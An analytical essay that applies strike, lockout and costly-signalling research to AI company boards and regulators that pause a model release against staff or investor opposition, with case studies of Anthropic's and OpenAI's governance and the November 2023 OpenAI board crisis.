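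The same problem could badly distort the record of disputes between boards and staff. Imagine 100 boards whose staff consider a revolt. At 40 of them, the staff are so strong that the board drops its plan at the first warning. At another 30, the staff are so weak that they do nothing. At the remaining 30, there is an open dispute, and the staff win 12 of these. Anyone who counts only open disputes will conclude that staff get their way 40% of the time, when the true figure is 52%. If the 40 strong groups were weak instead, staff would get their way only 12% of the time, but the open disputes would look exactly the same.

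Between 1881 and 1890, workers won concessions at an average of 62% of the establishments where they struck, and this rate changed little from year to year through booms and slumps. Biggs takes this as a sign that workers chose to strike when they had a better than even chance of winning. When their position worsened, many presumably decided not to strike rather than strike and lose.

Open disputes are more useful for learning what determines who wins once a fight has begun, but selection can distort this too. Staff with no other job offers may revolt only if they have another advantage, such as a powerful investor's support. They would then win about as often as staff with many offers, and outside options would seem to matter less than they do.

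## Lockouts, replacements and reserves

Workers in the 1880s tended to win when a strike cost them little and their employer a lot. Either side can try to limit its own losses in advance. An employer can bring in other workers, or lock out its staff at a time of year when it has little to lose, and a union can save money for strike pay. If a strike would cost a firm $10 million a week, and replacement workers would recover $6 million of that after their wages, the firm's holding cost falls to $4 million a week.

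Losses expected later in a dispute affect the settlement more than losses at the start. Cramton and Tracy give the example of a firm with enough inventory for the first 30 days of a dispute over a three-year contract. With interest at 10% a year, the terms of even a first-day settlement depend 97% on the two sides' positions after the inventory runs out. A month's inventory therefore barely improves the firm's terms, and it tends to prolong the dispute because the firm feels little pressure at first. A board that can sustain a pause for only a month has a similar problem.

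### Replacing the people who walk out

The option of hiring replacements can reduce wages even if the firm never uses it. Suppose a strike would end at a wage of 70 without replacements and 60 with them, and that hiring and training them would cost the firm as much as a wage increase of 2. In Cramton and Tracy's model, the union asks for 62 and the firm accepts, because replacing the strikers would leave it no better off.

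Firms in this model hire replacements only when the union doesn't know how much that would cost them. Suppose the cost could be either 2 or 6. The union can ask for 62, which every firm accepts, or for 66, which only high-cost firms accept. If the two costs are equally likely, asking for 66 brings in 63 on average, so the union asks for 66 and half of the firms replace their workers. If the union thinks 80% of firms have low costs, asking for 66 brings in only 61.2 on average, so it asks for 62. A firm that can prove its costs are low therefore avoids the strike. A board with a successor ready to take over should probably tell the staff.

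Cramton and Tracy found that when American contract talks failed in the 1980s, unions that faced a higher risk of replacement were less likely to strike and more likely to keep working under the old contract. Firms were less likely to hire replacements if their workers were experienced or the local labour market was tight. Both conditions often apply to senior AI engineers, so a board can't count on filling their jobs quickly.

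### When the law forbids replacements

Quebec has banned replacement workers during strikes since 1978 and British Columbia since 1993, while Ontario had a ban from 1993 to 1995. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy (1999) estimated the effects in *Impacts of Strike Replacement Bans in Canada*, using records of private-sector negotiations and strikes from 1967 to 1993.

| Outcome | Without a ban | With a ban |
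|---|---|---|
| Chance that a negotiation leads to a strike | 14.7% | 26.9% |
| Average length of a strike | 54 days | 86 days |
| Expected strike days per negotiation | 8 | 23 |
| Real pay under the new contract | – | 4.4% higher |

For an average contract, covering about 1,500 workers, a ban on replacement workers left the union an estimated 2.9 million Canadian dollars better off and the firm 4.8 million worse off. Most of the 1.9 million difference is output and wages lost to the extra strike days.

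A ban on replacement workers makes holding out more expensive for the firm, which should make it give in sooner. Strikes may have become longer anyway because the ban also removed the risk that strikers would lose their jobs to replacements, so they could hold out longer.

These estimates come mainly from Quebec, and only the increase in strike length is clearly too large to be due to chance. A fuller paper from the same project, *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (1999), puts that increase at about 24 days instead of 32. It also finds that strikes were already more frequent in the five years before a ban, so governments may have been reacting to unrest. If that unrest had been temporary, the apparent effect of Quebec's ban should have faded, but it didn't decline sharply in later years.

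Other researchers found smaller effects. The same paper cites an estimate by Gunderson and Melino of only seven extra days, and a study of manufacturing by John Budd that found no significant effect on strikes or pay. *The Laws of Unintended Consequence* (Dachis and Hebdon, 2010) used data that continued long after the bans of 1993. It found that strikes were longer and more frequent under the bans, but pay was about 3.6% lower, possibly because firms had moved their investment elsewhere. The effects of bans were no longer statistically significant when Quebec was excluded. *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strike Activity and Wage Settlements* (Dachis, Campolieti and Hebdon) found that such laws had no significant effect on how often strikes occurred, though some affected their length and the resulting pay.

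Bans probably lengthen strikes, but their effect on pay is uncertain. If firms respond by investing elsewhere, workers could win more strikes and still end up with lower pay.

Canada brought in a stricter ban for federally regulated industries on 20 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Canada Labour Code related to replacement workers* (2025), employers may not use contractors, volunteers or recent hires to do strikers' work, and they face fines of up to $100,000 a day. They may still use replacements to prevent threats to life, health or public safety, but must first offer the work to the strikers. The employer and union must settle which services will continue before either can give notice of a strike or lockout.

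The courier DHL Express was in a labour dispute when the ban took effect. It had locked out more than 2,100 workers on 8 June and kept operating. CP24's *DHL Express Canada workers ratify new agreement, move to end strike* (2025) reports that the union accused DHL of using replacement workers and that DHL did not deny this. On 20 June the company shut down, which DHL (2025) attributed to the dispute and the new law. Five days later it had a tentative agreement with the union.

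DHL had offered a 15% rise over five years and the union had wanted 22%, according to FreightWaves' *DHL Express Canada reinstates service after workers ratify labor deal*. They settled on 15.75% over four years, which raised the average annual increase from about 3% to almost 4%. The timing suggests the ban put pressure on DHL. But the workers had been off the job for more than two weeks by then, and they too accepted less than they asked for.

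### Lockouts

Lockouts let employers choose when a dispute begins, but few employers use them. Cornell University's Labor Action Tracker counted 298 strikes and 5 lockouts in the United States in 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* (2026). Official American statistics combine the two and leave out stoppages involving fewer than 1,000 workers. In Cramton and Tracy's sample of large negotiations from the 1970s and 1980s, about 20 negotiations, or 0.4%, involved a lockout.

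There are several possible reasons why lockouts are rare. A firm may face a large bill if the labour board finds that it acted unfairly. In 21 states, locked-out workers could claim unemployment benefits, partly at the firm's expense. Workers may also cooperate less after they return. A safety board that suspends dissenting staff runs a similar risk, since it may need their help to fix the fault that led to the pause.

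Averages over so few cases would be a poor guide to how long lockouts last or who concedes, especially since employers presumably choose lockouts when they expect to win.

Team owners won the National Hockey League's lockout of 2004–05. They locked out the players in September 2004 to get a cap on each team's total salaries. The owners had reportedly set aside $300 million, and the league said many teams were losing money even when they played. Hundreds of players found work in European leagues, usually for much less pay.

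In February 2005 the National Hockey League offered its players' union a salary cap of $42.5 million per team, while the union wanted $49 million. They couldn't agree, and the league cancelled a season that would normally have brought in about $2 billion. In July the players accepted a 24% pay cut on existing contracts and a cap tied to the league's revenue. The cap for the first year was $39 million, $3.5 million less than the league had offered in February. But revenue recovered quickly, and the cap rose above $42.5 million the following season.

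Major League Baseball's owners, also seeking a salary cap, locked out their players on 2 December 2026, just after the previous agreement expired. Brandt and Blum (2026), in *MLB officially locks out players; labor fight risks 2027 season*, report that Commissioner Rob Manfred wanted to avoid a repeat of 1994. That year the players worked without a new agreement until August and then struck, which ended the season without a World Series. By starting the dispute in winter, the owners have prevented the players from waiting until a strike would do the most damage.

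No one misses any games in December, so neither side is under much pressure yet. Brandt and Blum report that the two sides are unlikely to move significantly on money before spring training begins in mid-February. In Cramton and Tracy's model, a deal reached before then would still depend largely on what each side expected to lose if the season didn't start.

Some in baseball's management also hope that the players will split. On the 99th day of the previous lockout, in March 2022, all eight members of the union's executive subcommittee voted against a proposed agreement, but the player representatives backed it 26 to 4, which was enough to approve it. A board facing a staff revolt might find a similar difference between the organisers and those who only signed the letter, but it shouldn't count on this. Baseball players stayed united against a salary cap throughout the seven-and-a-half-month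 strike of 1994–95.

### Strike funds and mutual insurance

A union with 2,000 members and a strike fund of $10 million can pay each of them $500 a week for ten weeks. This lowers the cost of striking, but an employer that knows the size of the fund can calculate when the money will run out.

Skeels and McGrath, cited by Cramton and Tracy, found that American unions with more liquid assets per member were significantly more likely to strike. The money may not be the cause, because a union that expects to strike has a reason to save. Public benefits are a better test, since unions don't decide who is eligible. New York and Rhode Island paid unemployment benefits to strikers after a wait of seven or eight weeks, and Hutchens, Lipsky and Stern found that strikes were more frequent there, though their estimate was imprecise. These studies suggest that reserves make workers more willing to strike,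 but they don't show whether workers with reserves win more often.

Airlines can't stockpile flights before a strike. In 1958, six large American carriers agreed to insure one another instead, under a Mutual Aid Pact (described by Cramton and Tracy). When one had a strike, the others paid it a share of the extra revenue they earned as a result. From 1962 the pact guaranteed a struck airline at least 25% of its normal operating expenses, and from 1969 between 35% and 50%, depending on how long the strike lasted. By the time the pact ended in 1978, members had transferred more than $611 million. In Cramton and Tracy's model, such a pact should lead to fewer strikes and lower wages. The transfers show that airlines used the pact, but not whether it reduced strikes or wages.

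AI companies could insure one another against the cost of a safety pause. Suppose a company pauses a product and its rivals gain $20 million a week in sales. If the rivals gave the company half of that, the pause would cost it $10 million a week less, and they would have less reason to want the pause to continue. Competition authorities might object, and a company that never expected to pause would have little reason to join.

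When both sides have reserves, a dispute can last longer without changing who wins. In the war of attrition with private values, halving everyone's holding cost doubles the length of the dispute but leaves the winner and each side's total cost unchanged. Rules that keep essential services running during public-sector strikes may have a similar effect, since they reduce the pressure on both the government and the union. Dachis and Hebdon estimate that such rules made these strikes about 60% longer, although the result is only marginally significant.

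### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is responsible for air safety in the United States, withstood a strike by most of its air traffic controllers. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), wanted a large pay rise, a 32-hour week and better retirement terms, and argued that the job's stress justified them. About 13,000 controllers walked out on 3 August 1981, although federal law prohibited them from striking. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 1,300 did, and he dismissed more than 11,000 who did not.

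The controllers had good reason to think they were irreplaceable, because it took years to train a new one. But the FAA had prepared a contingency plan that needed fewer controllers. The plan limited flights at the busiest airports and spread traffic out, so that supervisors, non-striking controllers and several hundred military controllers could handle what remained. Airlines could fly only about half their schedules at first, but service soon improved. The airlines bore much of the immediate loss, so the government lost less by holding out than the disruption might suggest.

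The FAA won the dispute within weeks, and in October 1981 the Federal Labor Relations Authority stripped PATCO of its right to represent controllers. The FAA had expected to restore staffing within about two years, but it took most of the decade. The government refused to rehire the dismissed strikers until President Clinton lifted the ban in 1993.

PATCO warned that flying had become less safe. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated in the autumn of 1981 and concluded that the system was operating safely, but it was concerned about fatigue and stress among the remaining controllers. Major accidents are so rare that a short period without a rise in crashes couldn't rule out a moderate increase in risk. Restricting traffic probably helped, and running a full schedule with so few experienced controllers would have been much riskier.

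Cramton and Tracy think the dismissals also contributed to the decline in American strikes during the 1980s, by signalling that the public would accept replacement workers. They call the evidence suggestive, and other changes in the labour market could explain the decline.

### What a board or regulator can prepare

A board that may have to dismiss its chief executive needs a successor who has already agreed to serve and knows why the board is acting. An interim leader who learns the reasons only after taking the job may side with the staff, leaving the board with nobody to run the company. Preparing a successor secretly is difficult, and staff who find out may conclude that the board had made up its mind before hearing their side. Routine succession planning is less likely to give that impression.

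The board also needs to know which staff it can't do without. Like the FAA, it can reduce the work that has to continue. Keeping a product off the market takes fewer people than launching it, but the company must still secure its systems and maintain the products already in use. If three people know how to run a critical system and each has an 80% chance of leaving, there is a 51% chance that all three will go. Training three more people lowers the chance of losing everyone to 26%. Colleagues often leave together, so the risk is probably higher. Retention payments and a clear explanation of the decision might persuade some staff to stay. The board could also agree with staff beforehand which safety work will continue in any dispute, much as Canadian employers and unions must now do for essential services.

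Replacing safety staff is riskier than replacing salespeople, because inexperienced testers may miss faults. If too few qualified people remain, the board should extend the pause or withdraw other products instead of asking newcomers to approve products.

A board should keep its reserves where its opponents can't withhold them. A company with $500 million in the bank and another $500 million promised by an investor can rely only on the money in the bank if that investor opposes the pause. The same applies to computing power from a supplier that is also an investor or could hire the company's staff. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees in 2023 shows how suddenly a partner can strengthen a board's opponents. Contracts with a second supplier help only if the company can move its work there in time.

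A regulator relies less on revenue from the product it blocks, but it may depend on the industry for fees, technical advice or staff. It can prepare by securing a budget that companies can't cut off, keeping independent experts under contract and setting aside money for litigation. It should also find out who else could supply the service if a company withdrew. Alternative suppliers can help the other side too. The Pentagon turned to other AI companies after its dispute with Anthropic in 2026, so a body that expects to be indispensable should check how quickly its opponent could replace it.

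## What makes a commitment believable

A board that has prepared for a dispute must still convince its opponents that it will see the dispute through. Words alone won't convince them, so the board needs what economists call a costly signal, an act that is easier for a determined party to take than for a bluffer.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to send a credible signal. It can sink costs by spending money it won't get back whether or not it later backs down, for instance on mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer only if it backs down, typically by making a public threat that its own voters would punish it for abandoning.

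### Why a bluffer won't copy the signal

Suppose the staff in the paused release don't know whether the board is determined or weak. Winning is worth 60 to a determined board and 20 to a weak one, and holding out through a full revolt would set either board back 50. A determined board would therefore hold out, for a net gain of 10. A weak board would have a net loss of 30 if it held out, so it gives in as soon as the staff revolt. Staff who think the board is weak will certainly revolt, while staff who think it is determined will back off half the time.

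| What the board does beforehand | Average result for a determined board | Average result for a weak board |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Spends 12 that it can't get back | 23 | −2 |
| Agrees to pay 24 if it concedes | 35 | −2 |

The weak board copies neither signal. If it spent the 12, it would win 20 half the time, an average of 10, which is less than it spent. If it agreed to the penalty, it would win 20 half the time and pay 24 the other half, an average loss of 2. The determined board gains from either signal, but it does better with the penalty because it never has to pay the 24.

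Fearon similarly found that leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal, and that on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. In the example, a penalty of 40 would make even the weak board fight, because it would lose only 30 by fighting. A board that had overestimated its own strength would then be stuck in a dispute it ought to leave. Real leaders sometimes bluff, which Fearon regarded as a puzzle for his theory.

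A board could sink costs by refunding advance orders. It could tie its hands by signing a contract to pay an outside research institute a large sum if it released the product before the product passed a named test. A promise that the directors will resign if they give in is a much worse choice, since the staff may want them to resign. The condition should be a test result rather than a date, so that the board owes nothing if the product passes early.

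### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applies this reasoning to AI and adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, published the report. Toner was also a director of OpenAI, and the report's praise of Anthropic for delaying a release annoyed OpenAI's chief executive, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

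| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking the commitment | Promising publicly to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | In future, as the commitment continues | Accounting for how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can offset them later | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

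A company that spends more to make a model interpretable might recover some of the money later, for example if engineers find faults faster. This would make the spending a reducible cost, one of two kinds of costly signal that the political scientist Kai Quek added to the two already recognized. In the experiments reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found that all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, but that reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

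Preparing for a dispute works in much the same way, which is encouraging for boards. Training replacements for people who might leave costs money at the start, but the board recovers much of it if there is a walkout. The training is therefore cheaper for a board that means to hold out than for one that expects to give in and never use the replacements.

A weakness of instalment costs is that the sender can stop incurring them. But if a company has let outside inspectors in every quarter, people will notice when it turns them away. CSET also cautions that audiences may misread signals. A customer may think a company that delays a product for safety is merely slow, even if a regulator sees the delay as responsible.

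### Whether anyone punishes a broken promise

A public promise constrains a board only if someone will penalize it for breaking the promise. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, and they disagree about how large it is.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) asked 1,127 American adults to read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president stayed out of it, and others that the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but roughly half of respondents disapproved of the president after the empty threat, compared with about a third when the president stayed out, a difference of about 16 percentage points. Disapproval was higher still if the president had escalated further before backing down.

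Some of that disapproval may have nothing to do with broken promises. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) found in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that people also punish a president for having threatened force at all, especially if they dislike military action. Staff who think a pause was foolish from the start would presumably react the same way.

Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in real crises found few. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, concluded that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what leaders said earlier. Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them.

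Schultz had anticipated this objection in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001). Leaders who would be punished severely for backing down don't back down, so the cases historians can observe are mostly those in which the penalty was small. The same selection distorts the record of strikes. Selection can explain why so few leaders suffered for retreating, but it doesn't so easily explain why their opponents seem to have given little thought to whether they would. A survey in which people lose nothing by disapproving probably overstates the penalty, and a board shouldn't rely heavily on it.

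When a board lifts a pause under pressure from staff, the people closest to it will applaud, so any punishment has to come from regulators, customers who chose the company for its caution, or the wider public. These groups may not know enough about the tests to tell whether the board gave in or changed its mind. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) found that presidents lost less support for retreating if they said that new information had persuaded them. This explanation protects a board that has honestly revised its view, but a board that gave in to pressure can use it too.

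### Who can remove the body's members

Legal protection depends less on public opinion. How much of it a body has depends on who can remove its members, who can override it, who can rewrite its rules, and who controls its money and information.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all of its directors, so investors can't vote them out. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces the foundation's power to a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general during its 2025 restructuring. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, where, as the tax-law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's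 board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so public shareholders can't outvote them however many shares they buy. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the trust elects four directors and the founders three, though one of the trust's four needs an additional approval.

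The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. A trustee who takes an unpopular position has to satisfy only the other trustees, but has to do so every year.

An empty seat can weaken a body as much as a dismissal. The pseudonymous writer loops (October 2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four board seats the trust fills had been vacant since May. The trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

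### Who can override it

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone acting in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The safety committee can halt the release, but it has to step in to do so. If it hesitates or receives the test results late, the release goes ahead.

Anthropic's trust has no comparable power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a director of a law school's AI programme, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. To stop a release, the trustees would probably have to persuade the directors, or replace them with people who would then instruct the chief executive. That might take weeks, but a dispute over a release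 may be over in days. The board does have its own safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members in October 2026 were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees receive a special class of shares that carry votes only on certain matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as giving them tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

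If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is well protected against investors but much less protected against founders whose staff support them. A chief executive backed by his staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. But Anthropic's employees might also use their votes to defend the trust against the founders, which staff without votes could do only by threatening to leave.

### Who can rewrite its rules

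Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment when it introduced the trust in 2023, and it wanted a way to correct mistakes. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

Big investors such as Amazon and Google now look less likely to help assemble such a majority than critics feared. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. The trust's future depends much more on the founders.

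The founders' power also has limits. If most of them can't agree how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. After that, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board in a single election.

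Secrecy makes these protections less useful as signals. Before the listing, loops found no provision in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Opponents who can't read the rules can't tell how hard it would be to remove the trust, so they may be tempted to try removing it.

OpenAI's protections rest partly on its promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Either could sue the company for breaking them, although both are elected and may have other priorities. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose, but a promise to a state is firmer than that general duty. In 2025, Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reported that no court had ever held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable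 for neglecting its purpose.

More shareholders could mean more pressure to revise the rules. OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but said it hadn't decided on the timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

### Who controls its money and information

Investors without votes can still set conditions on their money. *Obsolete* reports that SoftBank invested $30 billion in OpenAI with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring didn't go through. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of the company's unusual governance. If so, nonprofit control was a costly signal because it deterred investment, and the company chose to reduce that cost.

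Anthropic's listing reduced its dependence on any single investor. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale of shares. But its existing contracts, mostly for computing, oblige it to pay $70.7 billion between October 2026 and September 2027, or about $1.4 billion a week, even during a pause. With no revenue and no other expenses, the proceeds would cover those payments for about 20 months. A pause on one product would leave most revenue intact, so the company can probably afford a fairly long pause.

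Anthropic's suppliers may have more influence than its shareholders. Several companies that sell it chips or computing power also own shares in it, and their contracts determine when it can draw further financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Google, for example, has agreed to provide another $10 billion if certain conditions are met. Zinner says there's no sign that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

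A body also needs to know what the company is doing. Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain steps, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Advance notice helps only if the trustees can judge what they are told. The four trustees in office at the time of the listing were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees would depend on experts, many of whom work for the company, to decide whether a worrying test result justified a pause.

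### Safety policies that depend on competitors

AI companies also publish policies on what they will do if a model proves dangerous. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model with certain hazardous capabilities until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before relaxing its requirements, it must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing them, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind notes in its framework that its measures will do much less good unless other developers take similar ones.

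In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards. A later version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without such safeguards. In February 2026, a third version dropped the unilateral promise to pause. This version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, but the goals aren't binding.

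Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that a single company couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards. It took a similar position when it went public. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does too.

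There is a good case for this flexibility. If a rival will release an equally dangerous product anyway, a careful company that holds out may prevent little harm and lose its influence. Companies also wrote the early policies before they knew how to measure the dangers, so some thresholds were bound to be wrong. A policy that nobody can revise might lead a company to pause a harmless model or release a harmful one.

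A promise to pause has value only when pausing requires a sacrifice, and the sacrifice is greatest when rivals are pressing ahead. Anthropic withdrew its promise in those circumstances. Its staff, investors and rivals therefore have reason to expect that it would revise other promises too if keeping them required a large enough sacrifice. The public criticism it received was an audience cost, but was too small to prevent the change.

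Exceptions for competitors also weaken one another. Suppose several companies each promise to hold back a dangerous product unless another company releases one first, and each has an independent 20% chance of breaking its promise. The chance that all the promises hold is 51% with three companies and 7% with twelve. The company that wants an exception usually decides whether its conditions have been met, and commercial pressure may lead it to judge a rival's product dangerous when an outsider would not.

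A company could keep some flexibility and still make a believable commitment. It could let an independent evaluator decide whether a rival's product justified an exception. It could also promise that any weakening of the policy would take effect only after six months. The company could still correct its mistakes, but staff who wanted an immediate release couldn't get one by having the policy rewritten during a dispute.

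### How a central bank compares

Ben Bernanke, one of Anthropic's trustees, used to chair the US Federal Reserve, which has much firmer protection than the trustees do. Governments are tempted to cut interest rates before elections, and investors who expect this demand higher rates on long-term loans. Many countries therefore protect their central bankers from dismissal. Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". The Fed covers its expenses from its own income instead of asking Congress for money, and no official can overrule its decisions on interest rates. Congress can rewrite the Fed's rules, but only by passing a law.

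President Trump tested this protection in August 2025, while pressing the Fed to cut rates. He announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of the governors, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued. A federal court blocked the dismissal in September, and she voted at the Fed's next meeting about a week later. The Supreme Court left her in office while it considered the case, which it heard in January 2026. Staying in office during the case mattered more to the Fed's ability to hold its position than any later compensation, because a governor who wins her case a year later has already missed a year of votes.

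Protection from dismissal doesn't prevent other kinds of punishment. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened criminal charges over his testimony about renovations to its buildings. He called this a pretext for pressuring the Fed over interest rates. The Fed left rates unchanged later that month. Directors of an AI company who expect lawsuits or investigations would need someone else to pay for their defence, and should arrange this before announcing an unpopular decision.

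Regulators can't count on being treated like the Fed when a president tries to remove their members. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let the president keep members he had removed from two other independent agencies out of office while their cases continued. It described the Fed as a uniquely structured institution to which the same reasoning need not apply. A new AI regulator in the United States would resemble those two agencies more than the Fed, even if its founding law gave its members long terms.

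## Staff and investors against a board: OpenAI in November 2023

A board can lose a confrontation quickly even if it is almost impossible to dismiss. In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and nobody outside its board could remove a director. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. Tasha McCauley, a director, testified that she had seen the organisation as "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Yet the board agreed to take Sam Altman back less than five days after dismissing him as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him agreed to leave.

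Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. Musk lost, as KQED's *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics* notes, but the case made depositions and private messages public in 2025 and 2026. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that Musk's side selected them to support his claims. The witnesses were also describing events from about two years earlier, and most had a reputation to protect.

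### Why the directors acted

The board's six members were Altman, company president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman.

By the autumn of 2023 several directors had left the board, and Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Many of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

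*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that McCauley confirmed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Three concerned safety reviews. For example, she agreed that Altman had misrepresented the legal department's advice on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a review. The others were his failure to tell the board before releasing ChatGPT, his slowness to add a safety expert to the board, and a false claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board.

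Altman disputes this picture. He told the jury in May 2026 that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and disagreed with testimony that portrayed him otherwise (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). GeekWire reports that he said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the board about ChatGPT's release.

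The dismissal may not have been a safety decision. WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired to investigate, found that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. McCauley's list is compatible with that finding, because directors who rely on a chief executive to tell them whether a model has passed a safety review can stop trusting him without thinking that any particular model is dangerous. But acting on distrust left the board in a weaker position than the one in the paused release, because it could offer the staff only a judgement about the chief executive's honesty rather than an alarming test result.

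### From Friday to Sunday

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told her that night. She warned Microsoft the next day, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his dismissal.

The board told Altman of his removal at noon in California on Friday and immediately announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. It gave no examples. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023), the board also said that it anticipated "a seamless transition" and that Brockman would give up the chairmanship but stay on as president. Brockman resigned within hours. Three researchers also left, according to SiliconANGLE (2023): Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating AI risks; and Szymon Sidor.

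Sutskever had misjudged how employees would react to Altman's firing. Asked whether he had expected them to cheer, he testified that he had "not expected them to feel strongly either way". By the weekend, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. McCauley said directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

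OpenAI's executives met the board and warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'".

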